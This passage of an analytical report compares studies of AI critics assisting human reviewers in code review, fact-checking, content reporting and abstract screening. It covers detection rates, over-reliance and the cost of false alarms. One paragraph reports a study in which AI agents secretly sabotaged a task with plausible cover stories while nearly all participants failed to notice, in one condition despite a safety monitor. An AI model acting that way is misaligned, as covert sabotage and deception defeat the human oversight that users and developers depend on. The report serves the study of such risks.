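One possible reason is that ChatGPT mainly found faults the developers would have found anyway. The other is that they searched less carefully for the rest. Splitting the faults into those the critique names and those it passes over gives a rough idea of how much each could explain. If developers kept every correct comment, 42 of every 100 planted faults came from the critique, and they found only about 8 of the other 58 themselves, or 14%. (This mixes a mean with a median, so it is only approximate.)

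If developers' errors were independent of ChatGPT's, developers working alone would have found half of those 58, so reading the critique would have lowered their detection rate on the faults it missed by 36 percentage points. But if they would have found 90% of the faults that ChatGPT named and 50% overall, they would have found only 21% of the others, and the critique would have lowered that rate by just 7 points. Tufano and colleagues favour the explanation that the critique narrowed the search, but we can't tell by how much from the 50% figure alone.

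The lines that developers commented on support this explanation. Individual reviews covered about as much code with a critique as without one, but developers who had received the same critique tended to comment on the same places. Three developers who reviewed the Java number converter without a critique raised eight issues in places that only one of them commented on. Three developers who had ChatGPT's critique raised three such issues. If a team has two people review each change and both read the same critique first, they may miss more of the same problems even if each is as accurate as before, which would reduce the benefit of having a second reviewer.

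Developers also added fewer issues of their own. They kept about 7.1 of the 8.8 issues in ChatGPT's average critique, so about 4.7 of the 11.8 in the final review were their own, compared with 7.7 when they worked alone. Part of this drop is harmless, because nobody needs to report a problem that the critique already contains. (Tufano and colleagues put the average share of issues kept at 89%, presumably by averaging the percentages for each review.)

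Developers seem to be much choosier in their daily work than in experiments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that only 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions ended up in the code, compared with 56.5% of people's suggestions. These rates aren't directly comparable with the share of AI comments that reviewers keep in an experiment, since keeping a comment takes less effort than changing the code.

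### More comments, but mostly minor ones

With ChatGPT, the average number of issues reported in a review rose by about half, from 7.7 to 11.8, but the issues it added tended to be less severe. Tufano and colleagues asked two outside developers to rate severity from 1 (no need to fix it before approval) to 3 (must fix). The planted faults averaged 2.2, other issues that developers had found without help averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only loosely, though they rarely gave opposite extremes.

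In one comment that both rated as minor, ChatGPT called a method's logic sound and suggested adding comments to explain it, but did not mention the hexadecimal bug. The reviews also became longer, averaging 28 sentences instead of 16, so the programmer responding to them had more to read.

The critiques didn't save time either. Reviews with a critique took longer on average, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Even with the perfect critique, developers spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes writing them from scratch. They couldn't know it was perfect, so they still had to check each comment against the code.

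Meta found something similar in a randomised trial in late 2024. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written patches for their comments, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The delay disappeared when Meta showed the patches only to the code's author and collapsed them for reviewers.

### Why the two studies disagree

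Much of the disagreement between experiments comes from the quality of the critics. CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than the contractors did, while ChatGPT caught fewer than the developers in Tufano's study.

| | Reviewer alone | Critic alone | Reviewer with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT (comprehensiveness) | Lower | Higher | About the same as the critic |
| ChatGPT in Tufano's study (planted faults found) | 50% | 42% | 50% |
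| Perfect critique in Tufano's study (planted faults found) | 50% | 100% | Usually 100% |

In all three comparisons, people with a critique performed about as well as the critic alone. We would expect this if reviewers accept most of the critic's points and find little else. A critic that catches more than the reviewer would then improve the result, while a weaker one would add almost nothing. The findings are more consistent with each other than the headlines suggest, but three comparisons from two studies aren't much evidence for a general rule.

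The tasks also differed. OpenAI's contractors critiqued short answers, while Tufano's developers searched whole programs with up to seven planted faults, so they had more code they could neglect when dealing with the critic's comments.

The results also depend on which issues a study counts. OpenAI's raters judged whether a critique had missed any clear and severe problem, and scored nitpicks separately. Tufano and colleagues counted how many faults on a fixed list each review mentioned. If they had counted every issue, including minor ones, they would have reported a large improvement from the critique. A team comparing its own results with either study should first decide whether minor suggestions, such as adding a code comment, count as catches.

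### What better critics change

Both critics are now far behind the state of the art. Tufano and colleagues gave ChatGPT the program and a one-sentence request for a detailed review, and CriticGPT couldn't look at other files in a project. Current critics, like the ones Yang and colleagues tested on real bugs, can inspect a whole repository and use development tools.

Better critics can make the same reviewing habits much less harmful. Suppose developers again accept every correct comment and find only 14% of the faults the critic misses. If the critic finds 70% of faults, they would find about 74%. Even if they stopped searching altogether, they would find 70%, well above the 50% they find alone. But the faults such a critic misses may be the ones people most need to find, and a high average can hide poor results on a particular kind of fault.

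The November 2026 test by Shen and colleagues focuses on wrong patches that pass a benchmark's original tests, a difficult kind of error. The three Claude 5.5 models reviewed all 90 Django patches at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. They could read the repository and write and run their own tests, but had no internet access. The table shows the share of the 55 wrong patches that each model rejected and, in brackets, the share of the 35 correct patches it failed to accept.

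| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 33% (6%) | 53% (6%) | 55% (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 35% (6%) | 40% (9%) | 51% (9%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | 22% (6%) | 36% (20%) | 49% (11%) |

None of the critics caught much more than half of the incorrect patches, but they rarely flagged correct ones. This could make them more useful than a critic with a higher detection rate. In the running example, giving the critic a veto was justified only if a miss was at least 6.1 times as bad as a false block. For a critic with Opus's rates at high effort, that threshold would be about 2.2, if its errors were independent of the reviewer's. This estimate is rough because Opus rejected only 2 of 35 correct patches, so its actual false-flag rate could be from about 2% to 19%.

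The effort setting also affects how much a reviewer can infer from an approval. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and 6 of them were wrong. A reviewer who sees only "no problems found" can't tell such an approval from one that followed several test runs.

### Verdicts and comments can point in different directions

No people took part in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, so it measures how the critics would perform as automatic gates. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the critics accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the critic's comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. A human reviewer who read those comments and judged the defect more serious than the critic did could have stopped the patch. But a reviewer could also take the critic's approval as a sign that the defect was harmless, as some readers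 of mammograms may have done when the AI gave a suspicious area a low score.

The critics' rejections were often easy to check because 216 of 232 came with a demonstration, such as an input and the wrong output it produced, or a command and its result. Tufano's developers, by contrast, had to judge most of ChatGPT's claims by reading the code. If reviewers can rerun a demonstration in a minute, they should spend less time on false flags and be less likely to accept them.

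Even so, a demonstration doesn't settle whether the patch should be rejected. In 18 of 27 rejections of correct patches, the critic described a real defect that Django's official fix shares. The study still counted these rejections as wrong. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the models under test, classified the rejections, and no person checked their work.

Another problem with testing a critic on public code is that it may have memorized the answer. Opus could reproduce many of Django's official fixes from the bug report alone, but this didn't seem to help it review patches. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for bugs whose official fix it could recall in full, compared with 31% for bugs whose fix it could recall only in part. It may have judged patches by how closely they resembled the fix it recalled, but bugs with well-known fixes could also be harder to review for some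 other reason.

### Accepting a wrong correction

Critics often suggest corrections as well as report faults, and on sites such as GitHub a developer can accept a suggested change with one click. *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes people accept a wrong suggestion. Each of 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was correct, and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI.

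Participants in the experiment accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. A critic's wrong suggestions may therefore do the most damage on complex code, which is also where teams most want a second opinion. An acceptance rate measured on simple changes may not hold for complicated ones.

The label made no statistically supported difference, and the researchers found no evidence that it changed the effect of complexity, though small differences remain possible. The result suggests that a notice saying "written by AI" won't do much to make reviewers more careful. The experiment tested the effect of the label, so it doesn't show that people treat real AI and human suggestions alike. Those also differ in length, tone and the kinds of mistakes they contain.

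### Do fewer faults reach users?

None of these experiments followed the reviewed code into use to count the faults that reviewers missed, though several recent studies come closer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias in the review of AI-written code, and Crupi and colleagues plan experiments on how people and AI reviewers can work together.

The largest randomised trial took place at Meta, where a language model estimates the chance that each code change will cause a production incident. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. For half, the system assigned an extra human reviewer and displayed a warning if the author tried to release the change without resolving the risk. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason.

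With the new procedure, reviewers wrote 6% more comments and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The share of changes whose final version scored below the risk threshold rose by 9.6%. The time from publishing a change to releasing it rose by only 0.45%.

These signs are encouraging, but Paraspatki and colleagues call them proxies for review quality. The fall in risk scores is especially hard to interpret because the same model was used to flag the changes and to measure the improvement. Code authors could avoid the extra review by getting the score below the threshold, so some may have learned how to lower the score without making the code safer. Counting incidents would avoid this problem. The trial also tested a risk score, an extra person and a warning together, so it can't show how a written critique would help the original reviewer.

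Follow-up repairs are another possible measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined whether the developer who submitted a change also submitted a bug fix to the same repository within a week. Developers did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes than after others. But they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, which suggests they were simply busier. After adjusting for this, the study found no clear difference in repairs.

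This doesn't show that reviewers caught the faults in AI-written code equally well. About 45% of all changes were followed within a week by a bug fix from the same author, and many of those fixes must have been unrelated to the change. With that much noise, the measure could miss a real increase in escaped faults. The study also compared ways of writing code, not reviews with and without a critic.

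*Coding With "Enemy"* is the experiment that comes closest to counting the faults people let through. More than 100 participants spent about five hours on a programming task with an AI agent that secretly worked on a harmful side task, and 94% failed to notice the sabotage. The researchers attribute this to minimal code review, the agents' plausible cover stories and too much trust in the agents. One condition added a safety monitor, whose job is similar to a critic's. The 94% is a poor guide to how many ordinary bugs reviewers miss, because sabotage that an agent hides on purpose may be harder to notice.

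## What have experiments on reviewing text found?

Researchers who study how people review text often report separately how well people do when the AI is right and when it is wrong, which the code experiments mostly did not do. Much of this work covers fact-checking, where the AI judges a statement true or false, usually with reasons. A "false" verdict is a flag, and a "true" verdict works like a critique that reports no problems.

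### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI tested written critiques two years before CriticGPT. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise short summaries that answer a question about a longer text. One summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The model's critique was that the kingdom was in a video game, since the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve".

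Paid raters listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt with one click. The raters with critiques reported about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. They reported more at every level of severity, though most of the increase was in minor faults. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

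Raters working alone found fault with 54% of the model-written summaries, and raters given critiques found fault with 78%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean better review, because raters may have adopted false critiques, and nobody established how many of the summaries were actually faulty.

For a better test, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and record the flaw. The writers later checked whether raters had found it and judged whether the raters' other complaints were valid.

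| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques clearly helped raters find the flaws. Precision hardly changed, but raters reported more flaws overall, so they also reported more false ones, about 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23. Later, contractors who worked with CriticGPT showed the same pattern.

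The critic critiqued even perfect summaries, so raters never saw a summary without a critique. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would have assumed nothing was wrong when the critic flagged nothing, as some readers of mammograms seem to have done.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Writers had based the claims on Wikipedia and worded them to fool fact-checkers. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, both of these, or two ChatGPT explanations that argued opposite sides. The table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT's single verdict was right and when it was wrong.

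| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. On average, people were about as accurate with its explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and the explanation took them 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than if they had guessed. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they probably weren't growing suspicious. Those who did reject a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself.

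We can apply the break-even formula for the advisory arrangement here by replacing the critic's detection rate with the AI's accuracy. Compared with seeing only the claim, seeing the explanation raised people's accuracy by 26 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong, so the explanation helps if the AI is right more than 35% of the time. Compared with seeing the passages, it raised accuracy by 8 points and lowered it by 19 in those same cases, so the AI must be right more than 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, only just above that. These thresholds are rough because each group had only 16 people and a better model would make different mistakes.

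Giving people the passages as well as the explanation didn't solve the problem. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that a verdict can influence people even when they can check it.

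### What to show a person who checks facts

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed study of this question. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's assistant Gemini had given to real users. As an illustration, they give an invented answer about why some lakes are green, which includes the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", referring to phosphorus and nitrogen. Three trained raters judged whether each Gemini sentence was accurate, and the majority verdict counted.

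The researchers trained a Gemini model to check the sentences in five steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one, selected quotations, explained what they showed, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the model's confidence. For example, a sentence judged accurate in 30 of 40 usable runs received the verdict "accurate" with 75% confidence.

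The comparison of different kinds of help focused on 280 sentences where this confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right about only 60.5% of them. The researchers recruited ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the AI, eight saw different combinations of its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and the last saw two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The table shows three of the groups.

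| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(We calculated the 45% from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.)

Showing people the evidence alone helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped them more when the AI was right, but they did much worse than people without help when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and the remaining gain of 2.5 points could be due to chance.

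The quotations an AI critic finds can be useful even when its verdict is wrong. It may misread a good quotation, or find two that conflict and base its verdict on the weaker one. A person who sees only the quotations can still draw the right conclusion, but showing them the wrong verdict too gives them a reason to stop examining the evidence.

The best display also depends on which sentences people check. According to the figures in the table, adding the reasoning and verdicts works better than showing the evidence alone if the AI is right about more than roughly 74% of the sentences. The AI's accuracy on these 280 sentences was well below that. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some of the fuller displays helped people more than the evidence alone, but the AI was more accurate on those sentences than the people it was helping.

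People trusted the AI too much even though the tutorial and several parts of the display warned them that it made mistakes. In a further test, anyone who was right at least 80% of the time could earn a bonus equal to an hour's pay. People working alone did better than without the bonus on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% instead of 61.4%), so they apparently tried harder. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than people working alone for the same bonus.

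The group that saw arguments for both verdicts was right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the accuracy of people without help. The arguments seem to have neither misled nor informed them. Jain and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other display. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue for both sides.

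These results combine two kinds of AI error: calling a false sentence accurate (a miss) and calling a true sentence inaccurate (a false flag). People might trust a wrong verdict of "accurate" more readily than a wrong verdict of "inaccurate", or the reverse, and the combined figures would not show the difference. A team that cares much more about misses would therefore need separate figures.

### Sending people only the doubtful sentences

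The majority vote of several people was more accurate than the AI on the 280 low-confidence sentences, so the researchers used the vote for those and the AI's answers for the other 1,638.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 doubtful sentences without help | 89.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 doubtful sentences with its evidence | 91.3% |

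The AI alone made about 236 mistakes. The number fell to about 205 when people decided the doubtful sentences, and to about 167 when the reviewers also saw the evidence. This method depends on the AI's confidence predicting its mistakes, which it did only partly here. About 111 of the AI's mistakes were among the 280 doubtful sentences, and the other 125 were among sentences that no person would check. Even perfect reviewers could therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

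Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the method might do slightly worse on new sentences. But a range of cut-offs below 74% would also have beaten the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### Practice removed the benefit

The gain from 89.3% to 91.3% is harder to interpret because the two groups differed in more than the help they received. Those who saw the evidence took part later, and some had already worked on the earlier experiments, so they may have been better at the task for that reason alone.

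A third wave of experiments, with people from the same pool, supports this explanation. People working alone correctly judged 74.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Showing people the AI's evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. When people saw the AI's entire output, including its confidence, their accuracy was 70.0%, significantly lower than without help.

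In this wave, overall accuracy was 90.3% when people decided the doubtful sentences without help and 90.5% when they had evidence. The advantage of the evidence had shrunk from 2 points to 0.2, so much of the original advantage may have come from practice. However, this wave also had fewer votes per sentence, so overall accuracy isn't directly comparable between waves. Giving people the doubtful sentences still helped, because they remained much more accurate on them than the AI.

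An AI's verdict is less likely to help skilled people and more likely to make them less accurate. Someone who is right 74% of the time will usually do worse by deferring to an AI that is right 60% of the time. The best readers of mammograms had the same problem when the software marked mainly easy cancers. But here the same pool of people improved within one project, so help that was useful at the start was no longer useful by the end.

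### When people have little to add

In fact-checking, people knew things that the AI didn't, or at least made different mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for the same advantage in a wider range of work. Jain also led this study. More than 420 members of the public answered questions from nine existing test sets, which covered expert knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini.

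On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. Using confidence to decide whose answer to accept raised accuracy to 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

People and the AI mostly failed on the same questions. People were right about half the time overall, but they were right on less than a third of the questions the AI got wrong, which made up only 8.9% of all questions. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would still have raised accuracy by almost 9 points over the AI alone, so poor selection also limited the gain. On the deception tests, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In one of these tests, people were as accurate as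 the AI, but they caught attempts at social manipulation while the AI caught technical threats. The AI's confidence could not be used to identify the cases where people would do better.

The researchers also tested whether the AI could help people with the questions on which its confidence was lowest. People saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 such questions, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance.

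Xu and colleagues see this as a sign of over-reliance. The numbers also fit a milder interpretation, because people didn't do worse on the questions the AI got wrong. There were also more of those questions, so the 5.3 points account for about a third of the total improvement. People knew so little about these questions that a wrong suggestion couldn't lower their accuracy much, whereas the fact-checkers were right more than 60% of the time before the AI misled them. The second answer may also have helped occasionally, although people tended to settle on the first even when the second was correct.

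Another form of help split each question into smaller ones and asked people only about the parts where the AI was unsure. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not help people detect deception. The AI's smaller questions were about the subject of each conversation, not whether someone in it was acting suspiciously. In a conversation about gardening, for instance, people would check the gardening advice. A critic that comments on the wrong aspect of a text could misdirect a reviewer in the same way, even if every comment is correct.

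### One recommendation or arguments for each option

Arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance in the experiment by Si and colleagues, but people scored 14 points lower with them when ChatGPT was right. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) found a much better trade-off in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. European law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and give their reasons. The researchers built an imitation social network and had 450 people in Germany report two illegal posts, choosing which provision of German criminal law each post broke.

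A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one recommended provision with a short justification, and the rest saw arguments for and against each possible provision. For everyone with AI help, the AI was right about one post and wrong about the other.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
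| One recommendation | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against each option | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

On these figures, the single recommendation leads to more accurate reports than the arguments do only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the equivalent threshold was 60%. Both estimates are imprecise. The 4.7-point difference when the AI was right could be due to chance, and if the true difference is zero, the arguments would never lead to less accurate reports.

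The two experiments gave people different kinds of arguments, which may explain why their results differed. ChatGPT sometimes invented facts to defend the false side. When asked to support a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it wrote that he did, although he ranked fifth. Readers without the Wikipedia passages could not easily tell which explanation to believe. In the study of illegal posts, many of the less relevant provisions had only weak arguments in their favour, so the display helped people judge which ones to take seriously without choosing one for them. When the AI erred, it gave stronger arguments for a wrong provision, and people often recognised that these were flawed.

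People's accuracy fell much more when the AI suggested a provision close to the correct one than when it suggested something irrelevant. If a critic improves by making fewer absurd mistakes, the mistakes it still makes could therefore be more misleading on average.

The arguments helped people choose the right provision but didn't improve the written reasons they gave for their choice. These accuracy figures cover only illegal posts, so they don't show whether either display leads people to report harmless ones. They also compare two kinds of AI help, so they don't show whether either is better than none.

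### Experts who judged first

In a small experiment reported in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experienced teachers and tutors scored 12 teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise theirs. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with wrong ones. The experts disagreed with the wrong scores 44% of the time and with the correct ones 10% of the time.

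However, the experts rarely changed their own scores, doing so in 21% of cases after seeing a wrong AI score and 17% after seeing a correct one. They may have been harder to mislead, but also harder to correct, because they had already committed to a judgement. The AI noticed, for example, that a biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, an error all 12 experts had missed. On average, the experts' scores became more accurate after they saw the AI's unaltered scores, but practice may explain part of the improvement because no group scored the videos twice without AI.

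### Screening research abstracts

Screening papers for a systematic review in medicine fits the fixed rules from earlier sections unusually well. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, so researchers read the titles and abstracts of thousands of papers and decide which ones to read in full. An eligible study is the item they need to catch, and a vote to include a paper works as a flag. If they miss an eligible study, it never enters the review, but if they include an unsuitable paper, they only lose the time it takes to read it and reject it later.

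Usually at least two people screen each abstract. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, cite earlier research in which one person found 87% of the eligible studies and two found 97%. If one vote is enough to include a paper and the two people's misses are independent, the pair should find 98.3%. The pair missed 3% of the eligible studies, nearly twice the predicted 1.7%.

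A language model can replace the second person. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* describes two ways to combine a model's votes with a person's. "In parallel" is the either-flag rule, so one vote to include a paper is enough, and "in series" is the both-flag rule.

Sanghera and colleagues tested both on papers from 23 published reviews. On a set of 800 abstracts, three researchers working alone found between 72% and 78% of the eligible studies and wrongly included about 4% of the others. Six pairings of a person and a model found every eligible study when one vote was enough to include a paper. In the most precise of these pairings, the model had found every eligible study by itself. That model, GPT-3.5 with instructions that strongly favoured inclusion, also wrongly included 61% of the ineligible papers. The person added nothing to the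 detection rate and, because one vote was enough, couldn't remove any of the model's false flags.

People could not rescreen the full set of 119,695 abstracts, so for that set the researchers combined models only with each other. The table shows one of these pairs, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Who decides | Eligible studies missed, out of 271 | Unsuitable papers let through |
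|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | about 6,100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 | about 2,100 |
| Either one is enough | 17 | about 6,500 |
| Both must agree | 57 | about 1,700 |

Claude found 82% of the eligible studies but only 9 of the 26 that GPT-4o missed, or 35%. If their errors had been independent, the pair would have missed about five studies instead of 17. They also tended to wrongly accept the same papers, so accepting any paper that either model voted for let through fewer unsuitable ones than it would have if their errors had been independent. Adding Claude's votes to GPT-4o's caught nine more eligible studies and let through about 400 more unsuitable papers, or roughly 45 for each study. This is worthwhile if missing an eligible study is worse than reading 45 unsuitable papers.

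Four other pairs of models found all 271 studies. Each pair included GPT-3.5 with the same lenient instructions and correctly excluded only 38% to 42% of the papers, compared with 94% for the GPT-4o and Claude pair when either vote was enough. Most of the work therefore goes into finding the last few studies. The count of 271 comes from the published reviews, so it leaves out any eligible study that their authors missed.

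The apparent detection rate also depends on what counts as a correct inclusion. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* compared GPT-4o with people who were updating a review of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. The model passed every study that ended up in the review. But across the batches of papers, it passed only 58% to 100% of the papers that people had passed based on the abstract. Many of its apparent misses were papers that people rejected after reading them in full, so using the abstract decisions as the answer key would count correct rejections as errors.

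The work saved depends on the model's role. When a vote from either the model or a person is enough to keep a paper, a person must still read every abstract, so the model can save at most the second reviewer's time, which is half of the total. *Transforming literature screening* reports that models can cut one reviewer's work by 33% to 93%. If the other reviewer still reads everything, that is about 17% to 47% of the pair's work. Teams can save more by letting the model exclude papers before anyone reads them, but then nobody has a chance to recover the eligible studies it misses. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Llama 3.1 reduced the screening work by 62% to 97% across five reviews and found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies.

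A model too weak to exclude papers alone may still be useful as a second screener. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* found that two Llama models caught 67.5% and 80% of the relevant papers, and concluded that neither should exclude papers without a person. Suppose one of them worked alongside a person who finds 87% of the relevant papers, and a paper was kept if either voted to include it. If their misses were independent, the pair would find about 96% with the weaker model and 97% with the stronger one, close to what two people achieve. But if the model found only 35% of the papers the person missed, the same share that Claude found of those GPT-4o missed, the pair would find less than 92%.

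## What do false critiques cost in time and attention?

A false critique takes time to check. If the reviewer believes it, someone may also waste time changing sound work, or introduce a fault. Reviewers who see too many false critiques may stop reading the critic's comments and miss faults that it found.

In the running example, the critic flags 180 of the 900 sound items. If each flag takes five minutes to check, these false flags take 15 hours. If the reviewer believes one in six of them and each mistake wastes an hour, they take another 30 hours. A reviewer who loses patience and skips half of all the critic's flags would halve the time spent on false ones, but would miss about 14 of the 28 faults that only the critic had found.

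### How often a comment has to be right

The expression that Trębacz and colleagues use for the value of a comment covers checking time and the damage done by false alarms, but not lost trust. If p is the probability that the comment is correct:

value = p × saving − checking cost − (1 − p) × false-alarm cost

The comment is worth showing when this is above zero. Solving for p gives the lowest precision that justifies showing comments of a given kind:

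lowest precision = (checking cost + false-alarm cost) / (saving + false-alarm cost)

In the example above, checking takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes 10 minutes on average because it has a one-in-six chance of wasting an hour. The savings in the table are invented.

| Comment | Saving if correct | Lowest precision worth showing |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bug | 120 minutes | 12% |
| Small bug | 30 minutes | 38% |
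| Style point | 6 minutes | 94% |
| Typo in a code comment | 4 minutes | Never worth showing |

A single precision target for all comments therefore makes little sense. If half of a critic's comments are right, its warnings about serious bugs are well worth reading, but its remarks on style are a nuisance. Comments that save less time than they take to check are not worth showing, even if they are always right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook.

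The time needed to check a comment also varies widely. In a talk about work with colleagues, Trębacz describes thinking a comment was wrong and finding out only after an hour of digging that it was right. If checking always took an hour, a comment about a serious bug would need to be right 54% of the time instead of 12%. If the critic supplied a test that the reviewer could run in one minute, 8% would be enough. For the style point, the one-minute test would lower the requirement from 94% to 69%.

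The formula overstates a critic's value if it credits every correct comment with saving time, because the reviewer would have found some of those faults anyway. In the running example, checking all 250 flags takes about 21 hours, and the false alarms waste another 30. If all 70 correct flags counted, each would have to save an average of 44 minutes to make up for those 51 hours. But the reviewer would have caught 42 of those faults alone, so each of the 28 new catches has to save an average of at least 109 minutes. A team that tracks only precision would miss this, because a comment counts as correct even when the reviewer would have found the fault without it.

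### Why OpenAI's critic holds comments back

The formula treats each comment separately, so following it can mean showing comments that make people read fewer of the others. Suppose a critic has two settings, and every correct comment is about a serious bug.

| | Selective setting | Thorough setting |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per week | 10 | 30 |
| Correct comments | 8 | 14 |
| Net saving if people read every comment | 890 minutes | 1,370 minutes |

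Of the 20 extra comments, 6 (30%) are correct, well above the 12% threshold, so the formula favours the thorough setting. But if the extra false comments lead people to read only 60% of the comments, the net saving falls to 822 minutes, less than the selective setting saves when people read everything. The thorough setting loses its advantage once people read less than about 65% of the comments.

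OpenAI prefers precision in the critic its developers use because it expects people to bypass a noisy tool. During training, no developer has to read the critic's output, so checking takes almost no time and there is no trust to lose. If checking took no time and a false alarm wasted one minute, a comment about a serious bug that had a 1% chance of being right would be worth acting on.

Training checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a critic in daily use must infer what the developer intended, often from an incomplete specification. Wrong inferences produce false alarms. False alarms in training still do some harm. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that learns to satisfy its checker may produce overly cautious or stylised work. They train the two kinds of critic separately.

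A critic can sometimes gain precision without losing detection. When the team let GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Even with the same model and information, instructions can make the critic report only the most certain and critical bugs or share as many findings as possible. The team lets developers adjust this for each project, which fits the formula because the same bug does far more harm in a payment system than in a throwaway script.

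### What developers do with the comments

Teams seldom know how many of a critic's everyday comments are correct, because someone would have to investigate each one. Trębacz and colleagues hired experienced engineers to judge comments, but the task was still hard because the engineers hadn't written the code and didn't maintain it. Most studies therefore count what developers do after receiving a comment. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) lists the outcomes that recent industrial studies have treated as evidence of usefulness, including later code changes, closed discussions and reviewers forwarding the comment to the code's author.

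The rates depend heavily on the outcome measured. The table draws on Trębacz and colleagues; *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*; *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026); and *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a field study at the appliance maker Beko.

| Where | What counts as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The author changes the code | 52.7% | – |
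| 300 open-source projects | The suggested code ends up in the project | 16.6% | 56.5% |
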